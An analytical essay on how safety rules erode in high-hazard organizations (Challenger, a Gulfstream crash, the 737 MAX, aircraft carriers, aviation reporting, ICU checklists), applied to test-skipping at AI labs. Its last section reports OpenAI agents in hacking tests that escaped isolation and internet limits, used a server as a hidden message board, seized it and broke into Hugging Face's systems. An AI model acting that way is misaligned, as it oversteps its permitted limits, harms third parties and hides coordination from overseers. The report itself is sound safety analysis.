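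The effect of pay was clearer, because the researchers assigned it. When the second player received €1 a round whatever the result, reported matches fell from 81.5% to about 42%. Giving the first player fixed pay instead reduced them about as much. If the people who test a model share a bonus for launching on time with the people who launch it, giving the testers fixed pay might make their reports more honest. It would probably not be enough, since some second players lied even when only their partners could profit.

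### Four checks on one release

A lab may hope to overcome these problems by having several groups examine a release. American officials similarly put more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that such extra protection can reduce safety in three ways. An added part may have a fault that disables the whole system, as when a new guard is secretly working with the attackers. People may make less effort because they rely on each other, which Sagan called social shirking. Or an organization may take more risks because it feels safer.

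Suppose four groups check a model before release: the testers, a safety team, a review board and outside evaluators. The testers run ten of the twenty tests and expect the safety team to ask for more if it needs them. The safety team sees ten clean results and assumes the testers would have mentioned any problem. The review board reads a summary and trusts that the safety team has checked the details. The outside evaluators have a week, so they spend it on unusual risks and leave the basics to the lab. Executives then move the launch to an earlier date because four groups have approved the model.

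How much protection the lab loses depends on how much each group relaxes. Suppose any group working alone would catch a serious gap 75% of the time. If four groups were equally careful and made independent mistakes, at least one would catch it 99.6% of the time. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes an illustration by Sagan in which each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. In the lab, that would leave each of the four groups with a 30% chance of catching the gap. The chance that at least one would catch it would be 76%, almost the same as with one group working alone. With six groups, it would fall to zero.

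Bunn objected that nobody knew how strongly guards affect each other. If each added group reduces every group's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, instead of 15 percentage points, four groups catch the gap about 92% of the time. If the reduction is 5%, they catch it 98% of the time. On either assumption, four groups are clearly better than one.

Other researchers disagreed about how useful Sagan's argument was. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are possible, but not how strong they are in a real organization.

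Bunn also gave reasons why additional people can make each other more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A lone safety reviewer facing an executive and a launch date may feel similarly outmatched. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people for critical tasks, so that one dishonest person cannot do the damage alone.

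The case for several checks is strongest when the groups look at different evidence. If all four rely on the same results page, and the testers gave the model only one attempt at each task, everyone will see the same misleading results. Outside evaluators who run their own tests could catch a problem that everyone inside the lab missed. Each group also needs to know what the others have checked, so that it doesn't rely on work that nobody did.

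Bunn proposed using exercises to compare how well guard forces of different sizes perform. American nuclear facilities already stage mock attacks to test their defences. A lab could send a release file with a deliberate gap through all four groups and record who noticed it. Guards know when a mock attack is coming, which makes the exercise less realistic, so the lab would learn more if its reviewers did not know which file contained the gap.

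## How did rule-breaking become normal in high-hazard industries?

NASA had far more checks on a space shuttle launch than most companies have on a new product. Before every flight, it examined the risks in a four-tier review that was open to all and deliberately adversarial, and several safety organizations oversaw the programme. Yet the reviewers and safety organizations all let the shuttle fly for years with a known fault in its booster rockets. On 28 January 1986, that fault destroyed the shuttle Challenger 73 seconds after launch and killed all seven people on board.

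The fault was in the O-rings, rubber-like seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. A presidential commission found that engineers at NASA's contractor had objected to the launch the night before because they feared cold weather would affect the seals, but NASA's managers went ahead. The commission described an agency under severe schedule pressure, whose managers had broken internal rules to launch on time. Diane Vaughan believed this at first and chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. After years in the archives, she concluded that the launch decision was a mistake rather than misconduct.

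### How damage became acceptable

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls comparing the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's own procedures and finding that the managers' actions had followed the rules.

After severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which called for an extra review. A waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review. The commission took the constraint to mean that the shuttle should stay on the ground, and was angry that the manager in charge had waived it before every later flight. NASA had also recognized before the first flight that an experimental vehicle would always carry some risk, and its engineers had to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The commission was alarmed to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found the same words on charts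 for other parts of the shuttle.

Vaughan then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards and repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers discovered damage after a flight and officially treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, ran tests and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Their superiors agreed, and the shuttle flew and returned.

The standard moved because each decision became the precedent for the next. Engineers had originally predicted no damage to the O-rings. Suppose they then accept one millimetre of erosion because tests show that the seal would survive more. If the next flight returns with 1.3 millimetres, they ask whether the extra 0.3 matters, and no longer ask whether a seal should erode at all. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers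 had found erosion after 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger, including nine of the last ten.

Early on, the damage was easy to explain away because it appeared on only some flights, each case seemed to have its own local cause, and several clean flights might follow a repair. By the time damage was frequent, people had got used to it. Other problems also cost more. One manager told Vaughan that "we were just eroding O-rings", whereas the boosters' parachutes had taken up far more of the working day because a booster that sank was expensive to lose.

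Senior reviewers knew about the erosion too, but they saw little of the argument over it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. At the lowest tier of the review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. Outside safety inspectors came only occasionally and depended on the engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

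### Was it a gamble?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. He thought officials kept launching with eroded seals because they had got away with it the time before.

Vaughan replies that nobody at NASA thought they were taking that kind of chance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that accepted the damage. She also found that some of the famous warnings were milder than the commission made them sound. According to the commission, a NASA technician called the booster design "unacceptable" in a 1977 memo. He actually wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, and he listed several changes that would solve the problem. He later joined the team that made those changes.

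This is good evidence of what people believed, because many of the documents date from before the accident, when nobody needed an excuse. It is a much weaker defence of their reasoning, because a perfect record was compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. If the seals had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96^24, or about 38%. Vaughan calls the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment", so her disagreement with Feynman is mostly about whether NASA's staff were aware of what they were doing.

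The charge of gambling is most convincing for the final night. The forecast was about −1 °C, and the engineers lacked the data to show whether the seals would work below 12 °C. According to Sedlar and colleagues, the engineers were told they had to provide evidence for their concern, and the managers did not accept the lack of tests as a reason to delay. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, agrees that production pressure was critical to the decision but maintains that the managers broke no rules. She may well be right about that, but people can follow a procedure and still be reckless if it lets them treat missing evidence as reassurance.

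The dispute matters for prevention because a heavier penalty should deter managers who weigh the gains from a violation against the likely penalty, but is irrelevant to those who believe they are complying. Vaughan cites a study of misconduct in 17 public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. She accepts that managers did make such calculations in other cases, including a price-fixing conspiracy among American electrical equipment makers, whose executives admitted they had known it was illegal.

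### When approval moves too

People who littered in the parking garages could presumably guess that others disapproved. At NASA, the descriptive and injunctive norms shifted together. Flying with damaged seals became standard practice, and the people responsible reviewed it and signed off on it at every step.

This makes the drift harder to stop than littering. Sweeping up rubbish works as a signal because passers-by already know it should not be there, but NASA's staff saw no violation that anyone could visibly correct. Anyone who objected would have been challenging a decision colleagues had reached properly. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but said, "I'm not of that grade structure or anything".

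The Challenger disaster therefore suggests that approving one exception makes the next easier to approve. The same might happen at an AI lab that cut its required tests after a few uneventful launches. The disaster is poor evidence that people break rules because they see others break them.

The pattern returned at NASA 17 years later. Insulating foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on at least 30 missions, and the agency had come to treat this as minor. Sedlar and colleagues report that NASA downgraded the foam from an "in-flight anomaly" to an "action item" only months before Columbia's last flight. In February 2003 the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had punctured its wing. Vaughan wrote a chapter of the official accident report. The second disaster suggests that the first had not changed how the agency judged familiar damage, although two accidents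 at one agency are weak evidence of how common the process is elsewhere.

### A check that two pilots stopped doing

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had left on the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. They would have discovered this if they had followed the manufacturer's checklist, which required them to move the controls through their full range after starting the engines. Nobody had approved skipping that check.

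The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the data recorder of an aircraft that had overrun a runway. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) reports that the pilots had not made a complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs, and calls this intentional, habitual noncompliance.

The raw record in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) suggests that the pilots skipped control checks more often over time. They made at least part of the check before seven of the first ten recorded take-offs, but before only seven of the next 98. They last made a complete check before take-off 14 and crashed on take-off 176.

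The NTSB could not ask the pilots why they had stopped, so its explanation is partly a guess. People who repeat a check for years without finding a fault may begin to think it is unimportant and put their effort elsewhere. Skipping it then becomes what the group expects, and practice moves steadily away from the written procedure, which safety researchers call procedural drift. These two pilots flew almost exclusively with each other, so neither regularly met a colleague who still did the check. Large airlines constantly mix their crews, and strangers need the standard procedure to work together. New colleagues may therefore help keep a rule in use in the cockpit, even though they spread misconduct among financial advisers.

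The official rules never changed. The company's manual required pilots to complete every checklist and warned that they could lose their jobs for wilfully ignoring procedures. But the chief pilot, who was responsible for enforcing these rules, was one of the two men skipping the check, and the company did not monitor its flight data. Outside auditors had praised the company for best practices "consistently employed in all facets of the program". Both pilots had passed refresher training eight months earlier, which they could not have done without performing the checks, so they evidently knew the rule and followed it when somebody was watching.

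This was much closer to ordinary corner-cutting than Challenger was, and far easier to prove. Anyone who read the recorder data could see that the check was missing, whereas an inspector at NASA would have found a signed waiver.

### How common were skipped checks?

The NTSB asked the industry to find out whether other crews were doing the same. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, gathered data on 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. It published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016).

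| Check before take-off | Bedford crew, 176 take-offs | Business aviation, 143,756 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2 (1%) | 118,375 (82%) |
| Partial | 16 (9%) | 22,458 (16%) |
| None | 158 (90%) | 2,923 (2%) |

Partial checks were common, but almost nobody skipped the check as consistently as the Bedford pilots, unless a few crews flew most of the 2,923 flights without one. NBAA published only totals, which don't show whether many pilots occasionally forgot, which would suggest ordinary lapses, or a few had stopped checking altogether, which would suggest small groups with their own norms.

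The 16% figure also calls for some caution. NBAA counted a check as partial if the pilots didn't move every required surface all the way in both directions, and manufacturers describe the check in different ways, so some of these crews may have thought they had done it properly. But operators who volunteer their flight data are probably more careful than average, so the true rates could be higher.

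The crash, which killed seven people, and the widely read report on it seem to have frightened some crews, for a while, out of skipping the check entirely, without making checks more thorough overall. The share of flights with no check at all averaged 2.8% before the crash and 1.5% afterwards, but it had climbed back to about 2% by the end of 2015. The share with a partial check did not change significantly. In the last three months of 2015, after the final accident report came out, 17.58% of flights still lacked a complete check, almost exactly the average for the whole period up to then. The comparison has no control group, so other changes in those years could also have affected the figures.

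### Weak oversight and the Boeing 737 MAX

A mechanism should also have protected the Bedford pilots by stopping the throttle levers from moving more than six degrees while the gust lock was on. That limit would have kept the aircraft from gaining much speed. When investigators tested other G-IVs, the levers moved three to four times as far. According to the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the mechanism based only on engineering drawings, and nobody had tested whether it worked.

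Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX failed with far worse results. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. An investigation by the US House transportation committee, published in 2020, found that Boeing had been under great pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and had tried to cut costs, keep to its schedule and spare airlines the expense of simulator training.

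The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator. The committee found cases where these employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. It also found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, including a simulator test in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic.

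Withholding such a result looks like the deliberate misconduct that Vaughan ruled out at NASA. Yet Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations, and delegation was legal and long established. Deliberate misconduct and officially accepted weak standards can evidently occur together, since formal approval can hide a weak standard and commercial pressure gives people a reason to keep quiet about it. The case is weaker evidence about copying, because everyone on the programme faced the same competitor and deadlines and could have cut corners independently.

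### Thirty-three studies

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's idea to many other industries. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases and found 33 papers that used it to discuss safety in high-risk work, none of them about AI companies. Fourteen were about health care, and the rest covered oil and gas, chemicals, nuclear power, aviation, rail, firefighting and food processing, among others.

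The same themes recur across these industries. People get used to a risk, production pressure gives them a reason to take shortcuts, and nothing bad happens, so the shortcuts become routine. Leaders may tolerate them because they save time. Badly designed procedures also contribute, as when a broken barcode scanner leads nurses to stop scanning medication. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health care papers, but growing used to risk came up in only three. It came up in eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

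In a few workplaces, experienced staff taught shortcuts to newcomers, who may never have learned that they were breaking a rule. Senior people who broke the rules usually went unchallenged. New safety equipment could also encourage shortcuts, because staff felt better protected and saw less need for the older precautions.

The evidence behind these themes is thin. Most of the papers are conceptual or reinterpret existing accident reports, and few collected new data. Only one member of the review team coded the texts, and the team did not use a formal tool to grade the studies' quality. Sedlar and colleagues say that nobody has tested the model they built from this material. Their search also has a bias they do not discuss. They looked for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or a close equivalent, so accident investigations that found some other cause are probably missing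 from the 33 papers.

The papers also use "normalization of deviance" more broadly than Vaughan did. She introduced the term for engineers who believed, with good reason, that they were following procedure. Sedlar and colleagues apply it to people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures and suffer no consequences, which fits the Bedford pilots well. A company could catch the pilots with better monitoring, but it would have to question its own standards to see what was wrong with the engineers' decisions.

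### The organizations that never had an accident

Accident investigators nearly always find that somebody broke a rule. To know whether this helped cause the accident, they would also need to know how often people break rules when nothing goes wrong.

The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013, in which crews intentionally broke at least one procedure on 49% of flights. The Bedford pilots had taken off safely 173 times without a complete check.

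Small samples of accidents cannot show whether breaking procedures is dangerous. An earlier NTSB study covered ten airline take-off accidents between 1978 and 1990, and in six of them the crew had not started a checklist or had not performed it adequately. When researchers watched six airline crews at work in about the same period, two failed to perform all their checklists, and their flights did not end in disaster. The rate was higher among the accident crews, but the numbers are far too small to tell whether the difference is real. Better evidence comes from the large set of observed flights, where crews who broke procedures were substantially more likely to make further errors, though tired or less skilled crews might do more of both.

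The same problem affects Vaughan's account. Other agencies may have accepted one small anomaly after another and never had a disaster, either because they were lucky or because their engineers were right that the anomalies did not matter. Such cases rarely get book-length studies. A well-run organization also revises its standards in light of experience, and the Challenger case alone cannot show how to tell a sensible revision from a dangerous one.

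Vaughan (2024) partly corrects this by studying air traffic control as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right. The comparison is useful, but she still chose the case for its results. A stronger method would measure how well many organizations follow their rules before anyone knows which will have an accident. Flight recorders already make this possible for one simple check, but NBAA found that only about 1% of business aircraft operators had a programme to analyse the recorder data.

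## How have some high-hazard organizations kept their rules alive?

Before Vaughan chose air traffic control as a system that mostly gets things right, a group of researchers in California had taken an interest in it in the 1980s. They were studying what became known as high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) give air traffic control, Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers as examples. The carriers are the most surprising, because they work under extreme conditions with a young crew that changes almost completely about every forty months.

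### Stopping work on a flight deck

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers expected constant orders and salutes. During flight operations they saw something closer to a discussion among equals. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority and duty to halt flight operations immediately in the right circumstances, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

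In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, this rule means people have less to lose by speaking up. The public praise also shows everyone else on deck what the officers approve of. An AI lab would have something similar if a junior engineer could hold a release after seeing ten blank rows, and the chief executive then thanked the engineer in front of the whole company.

The crew also watches for much smaller errors. An aircraft lands by catching a cable with a hook on its tail, and separate teams set four braking machines by hand to match the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook out, while one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Up to a dozen people around the ship may listen as others repeat the settings aloud, and they react at once to anything that sounds wrong. The USS Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, after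 about a million individual settings, with no record of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

The organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call this attitude a "preoccupation with failure". According to Kroll and colleagues, people in such organizations treat near misses as information about the state of the system. On the carriers, this worked better for catching individual errors than for spotting trends. When somebody corrected a setting before the aircraft landed, nobody recorded it, so officers had no figures showing whether corrections were becoming more frequent.

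Rochlin and colleagues think the rapid turnover of crew helps preserve the rules, because nearly everyone on board is teaching somebody else. New officers question the usual way of doing things, and long-serving petty officers, who move between ships, have to defend it. The two Bedford pilots had no newcomer to question them. Turnover helps only if the experienced people still follow the rule and don't teach newcomers the shortcut.

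Even the Navy cuts preparation when time or money is short. One carrier lost two weeks of training to save money and had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea. The crew managed, but the researchers saw higher risks. They describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization whose people are reluctant to admit they aren't ready. Kroll and colleagues give a more serious example from SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for checking the quality of work on submarine hulls. To return the USS Scorpion to service sooner, the Navy dropped safety-critical work from its overhaul, which left it without SUBSAFE certification. It sank in 1968. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine, but the cause of the Scorpion's sinking is still disputed, so the missing work may not have been to blame.

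### What the carrier research can show

The researchers followed two carriers under four captains, through training and across the Pacific, and one researcher watched the first sea trials of a third carrier. They also talked to personnel of all ranks. This gave them a detailed picture of how people worked, but they were guests of the Navy and chose carriers because of their good record. They had no accident-prone carrier for comparison, so they could not tell which habits prevented accidents and which just happened to exist on well-run ships. They called their conclusions preliminary.

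*Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered only parts of organizations. An aircraft carrier's crew also has to navigate, manage supplies, and house and feed six thousand people, and it may do those jobs no more reliably than anyone else. In another of the book's examples, an inspecting officer asked about a step in a gun drill. Nobody could explain it until a veteran of the First World War recognized it as holding the horses. High-reliability organizations probably keep some useless rules too. If a lab never dropped a test, its engineers would eventually be running tests that no longer measured anything, and they might then take the useful ones less seriously.

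A good culture can also fail quickly. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing. The newsletter of APSF, an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, describes the submarine as going from high to low reliability within hours (APSF, 2003). It reports that the sonar operator and another technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their job descriptions required them to.

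### Immunity for reporting your own mistake

Sailors on an aircraft carrier are not punished if they stop work and turn out to be wrong. In American civil aviation, people who report their own rule violations get similar protection.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

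The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon decided that it would learn more if NASA, which does not punish pilots, received the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. Anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it without keeping a copy, then removes from the report any details that could identify the people involved.

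The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections. First, the FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and will not use them to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. Second, if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, as long as:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
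- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they should have noticed it.

| What the person reports | Can the FAA use the report against them? | What if the FAA finds out another way? |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation that meets all the conditions | No | It may record a violation but imposes no penalty |
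| Deliberate violation, neither a crime nor an accident | No | It can impose a penalty |
| Crime or accident | Yes | It can impose a penalty |

Most corner-cutting falls in the middle row, because people usually know when they are skipping a step. The limit is sensible, since without it a pilot could plan a shortcut and send in a form afterwards for protection. But it probably also means that NASA receives more reports of slips than of habits like the one at Bedford. A lab that copied the scheme would have to decide whether an engineer who knowingly ran half the tests should get the same protection as one who misread the test plan.

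NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of those. The system has collected more than 2.3 million reports since it began. These numbers show that people are willing to use it, but they don't measure how often people break rules. A rise could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they trust NASA more.

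### A violation, a rebuke and a lesson

NASA publishes selected reports in a monthly newsletter, which people read more than 1.5 million times a year. The February 2026 issue includes two accounts of a night landing by a regional jet (NASA, 2026). Close to the ground, the first officer said he would fly slightly below the normal approach path, which would shorten the landing. The aircraft then sank further than he had said, and an automatic warning sounded. He asked the captain to clear a display instead of correcting the descent. The captain took the controls, climbed away and later landed normally.

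In one report, the captain calls the manoeuvre "unacceptable" and blames normalization of deviance for other crews' low approaches. In the second, the first officer promises to stay on the correct path until closer to the runway.

Readers therefore learn of the violation along with a colleague's disapproval and a correction, much like the library visitors who saw somebody pick up a bag. The disapproval comes from the captain, a fellow pilot whom readers may take more seriously than a regulator. NASA neither checks the reports nor judges them. But the captain also suggests that low approaches are common, and a reader could take that as a reason to fly one. NASA doesn't say whether anyone has measured how readers fly afterwards.

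Some incident reports end with a new rule. In NASA's *New Year's Resolutions* (2026), a mechanic describes leaving a job on a small aeroplane's engine before he had fitted the pins that secure the control cables. Someone else signed the aircraft back into service, and the throttle linkage later caused an emergency in flight. The mechanic writes that nobody will sign for another person's work again, even if the owner is pressing them to finish quickly. An AI safety team that signs off on tests it did not run could learn from a report like this, whichever lab it came from.

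Such reports would be harder to keep anonymous in AI, because only a handful of labs release frontier models, while the United States has many thousands of pilots and mechanics. If a report described a model that shipped after only half its tests were run, engineers might guess the lab, and perhaps the team, from the month alone.

### When nurses could stop doctors

Unlike the carriers and the reporting system, intensive-care units in Michigan have a measured result. Doctors often place a thin tube, called a central line, in a large vein to deliver drugs, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Starting in 2004, the Keystone project asked staff to do five things: wash their hands, clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, cover the patient and themselves fully, prefer a vein below the collarbone, and remove lines the patient no longer needed.

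Staff had a checklist and a cart with all the supplies. According to *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control*, they also had permission to stop a colleague who skipped a step, so a nurse could stop a doctor.

*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006) covers 103 units. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of about 82%. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units were then reporting no infections.

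The fall in the mean is better evidence of a large improvement than the zero, because a unit could record no infections in three months by chance. An average unit had about 570 line-days in that time. At a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 line-days, it would average 0.8 infections per period and have none in about 45% of periods.

The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the evaluation had no control group. American Medical News (2007) reported that Peter Pronovost, who led the project, thought the extra attention to infections, rather than the specific steps, might explain the result. England then tried to repeat the project in more than 200 units under the name Matching Michigan. By the end, the infection rate was 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that units still waiting to join had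 improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, where the programme did not operate, also fell at the same rate.

Infection counts also depend on who looks for infections and how. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports a 60% fall in England but notes wide variation in how units detected and reported cases. The Michigan organizers asked that infection specialists from outside the units report the rates, whereas English units chose their own method. A lab faces the same problem if the team that skips a test also reports the results.

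Later research makes it likely that the Michigan programme helped. In a randomized trial elsewhere, hospitals that used it improved faster than the general trend. Another study found that deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Michigan hospitals than in 364 others in the region, although the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. In Spain, checklists alone did not reduce infections, but the full programme did. None of these studies tested the permission to stop a doctor separately, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

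The English programme may have added little because of how staff saw it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme. One of the 17 transformed its practices, five strengthened work already under way, and 11 changed little. The government had for years promoted the same procedures in a way many staff found punitive, and one doctor complained that the programme had been "dumped on top of us from above". After two training events, staff from different units did not meet again.

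Michigan's units met every six months and could compare their infection rates. Researchers later suggested that this contact helped the project succeed by creating a group norm, backed by persuasion and occasional threats against units that fell behind. Their explanation fits the evidence that people respond to what colleagues do and approve of, but they proposed it after the fact. An AI lab that ordered every team to adopt a checklist might get England's result, particularly if staff already resented its safety paperwork.

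### Nuclear plants that inspected each other

American nuclear operators put pressure on each other more formally. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends inspection teams to every plant that include experienced staff from other companies.

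The institute grades the plants, and chief executives learn the grades in front of each other at a private meeting. It can't fine a company or close a reactor, but a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. An executive who might ignore a government inspector's complaint would find it harder to ignore other chief executives.

The companies accepted this because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". Kroll and colleagues count nuclear power among several industries that changed once companies recognized that their survival depended on safety. They think this recognition is uneven at best in technology companies and AI research.

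AI labs would also have more to lose than electricity companies did by letting a competitor's engineers inspect them. Most American electricity companies had a local monopoly in 1979, so admitting a fault to another company could embarrass them but was unlikely to lose them many customers. The institute's success is also hard to measure, because it keeps its plant reports private and the government tightened its own rules after the same accident.

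### Accidents that good habits may not prevent

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island, arguing that some systems will eventually fail however careful their staff are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. At Three Mile Island, a minor fault became a crisis while the operators misread what the reactor was doing.

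Scott Sagan, who warned that extra guards can make a site less safe, tested Perrow's theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses, although the record looked highly reliable because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. He also argued that organizations learn less from near misses than they should, because people who fear blame have reasons to hide them.

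Air traffic controllers keep aircraft about five miles apart, a deliberately generous margin that gives them time to correct a mistake. Tight coupling, in which one failure quickly leads to another, is therefore partly a choice, and an organization can gain time by working more slowly.

As Kroll and colleagues summarize the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's response to concerns about added complexity, a safeguard can reduce risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Safeguards become dangerous when people add them as afterthoughts and then forget them as the system changes. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, because it reduces both risk and complexity.

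Accident records can't settle the dispute. Perrow expected serious failures to be rare, so decades without one fit both his theory and his opponents'. His argument is also about a different problem from corner-cutting, because the accidents he describes can happen when everyone follows the rules. For an AI lab, his argument means that completing twenty tests would not make a model safe once it runs inside thousands of other companies' systems. It is a poor reason to run only ten, because a launch can usually wait a week, and a delay doesn't set off failures that spread too fast for people to respond.

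### Culture is not something to install

Kroll and colleagues warn AI companies against copying just the visible parts of these organizations' practices, such as the right to stop work or the reporting form. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. In their view, a culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the organization has already agreed to accept the short-term loss. If managers reopen the argument each time, the employee can complain but can't overrule anyone.

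They are also doubtful about appointing an official critic. In experiments, devil's advocates have had limited effect when their dissent wasn't genuine or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. A lab reviewer who can comment on the ten blank rows but cannot delay the launch has little influence. Kroll and colleagues list safety review without veto power among the hazards they see in AI development.

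They argue that AI is not too new to learn from older industries, and their best evidence comes from software itself. Large technology companies use site reliability engineering to keep complicated online services running. Its main tool is the error budget, the amount of failure that leaders agree in advance to tolerate. For example, a service that promises to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, its engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again.

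The engineers therefore don't have to win a new argument before every launch. Leaders can often still overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and expects a written review of what happened. A lab could similarly rule that no model ships while test results are missing, and that any executive who makes an exception must sign an explanation.

However, an error budget works partly because failures are frequent, easy to measure and bad for business. Customers notice within minutes when a website goes down, but if a lab skips a test for weapons risk, probably nobody outside notices, and the company gains a week on its rivals. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit. They think a company can bind itself where reliability serves its long-term interest, and that regulation has to bind it elsewhere.

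## What is known about safety corner-cutting inside AI labs?

Outsiders usually learn what happens inside a lab when something goes badly wrong or when an employee leaves and writes about it. Since 2024, these episodes have created a sizeable public record, mostly about OpenAI. This record is about AI labs themselves, so using it doesn't require assuming that engineers behave like drivers or nurses. But it is weak evidence about causes, because nobody controlled which teams saw a colleague take a shortcut, and the people who describe the labs chose to speak.

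A statement's credibility depends partly on who makes it. A company's account of its own failure is most believable in the embarrassing parts, because the company had good reason to leave them out. Outside investigators have less to hide, but they depend on the company for access. Named former employees risk their reputations if they exaggerate. Unnamed employees risk less by exaggerating, but many still work at the lab and may know more about its current practice.

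### Three warnings before a break-in

OpenAI has given the most detailed account of a failure at any lab. In July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had fewer safeguards than the company's released products because the tests were meant to measure everything the models could do. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI intended each agent to work separately and without internet access, but the agents got around both limits and used a server for installing software as a message board.

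Staff noticed parts of this several times before the break-in. The dates come from the same account and from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The board's existence was still not apparent to the leaders who handled the July outage |
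| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July |
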